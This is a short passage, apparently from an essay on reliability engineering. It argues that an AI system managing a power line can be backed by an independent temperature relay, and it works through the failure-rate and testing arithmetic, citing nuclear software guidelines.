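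An operator can instead combine safeguards so that no single part needs a failure rate too low to test. According to Littlewood and Strigini, British nuclear guidelines never assumed that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so separate mechanisms had to provide the rest of the protection. The operator of the power line could do the same with a simple relay that cuts the current at 80°C. If the AI system's plans overheat the line in at most 1% of hours, and the relay fails at most once in 10,000 demands, both fail together in about one hour in a million. Checking the first rate takes about 1,000 hours, and 30,000 test-bench trips without a failure would support the second. The two rates multiply only if the failures are independent, so the relay would need its own thermometer and power supply, and it would have to keep working in the heatwave that caused the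 model's error.
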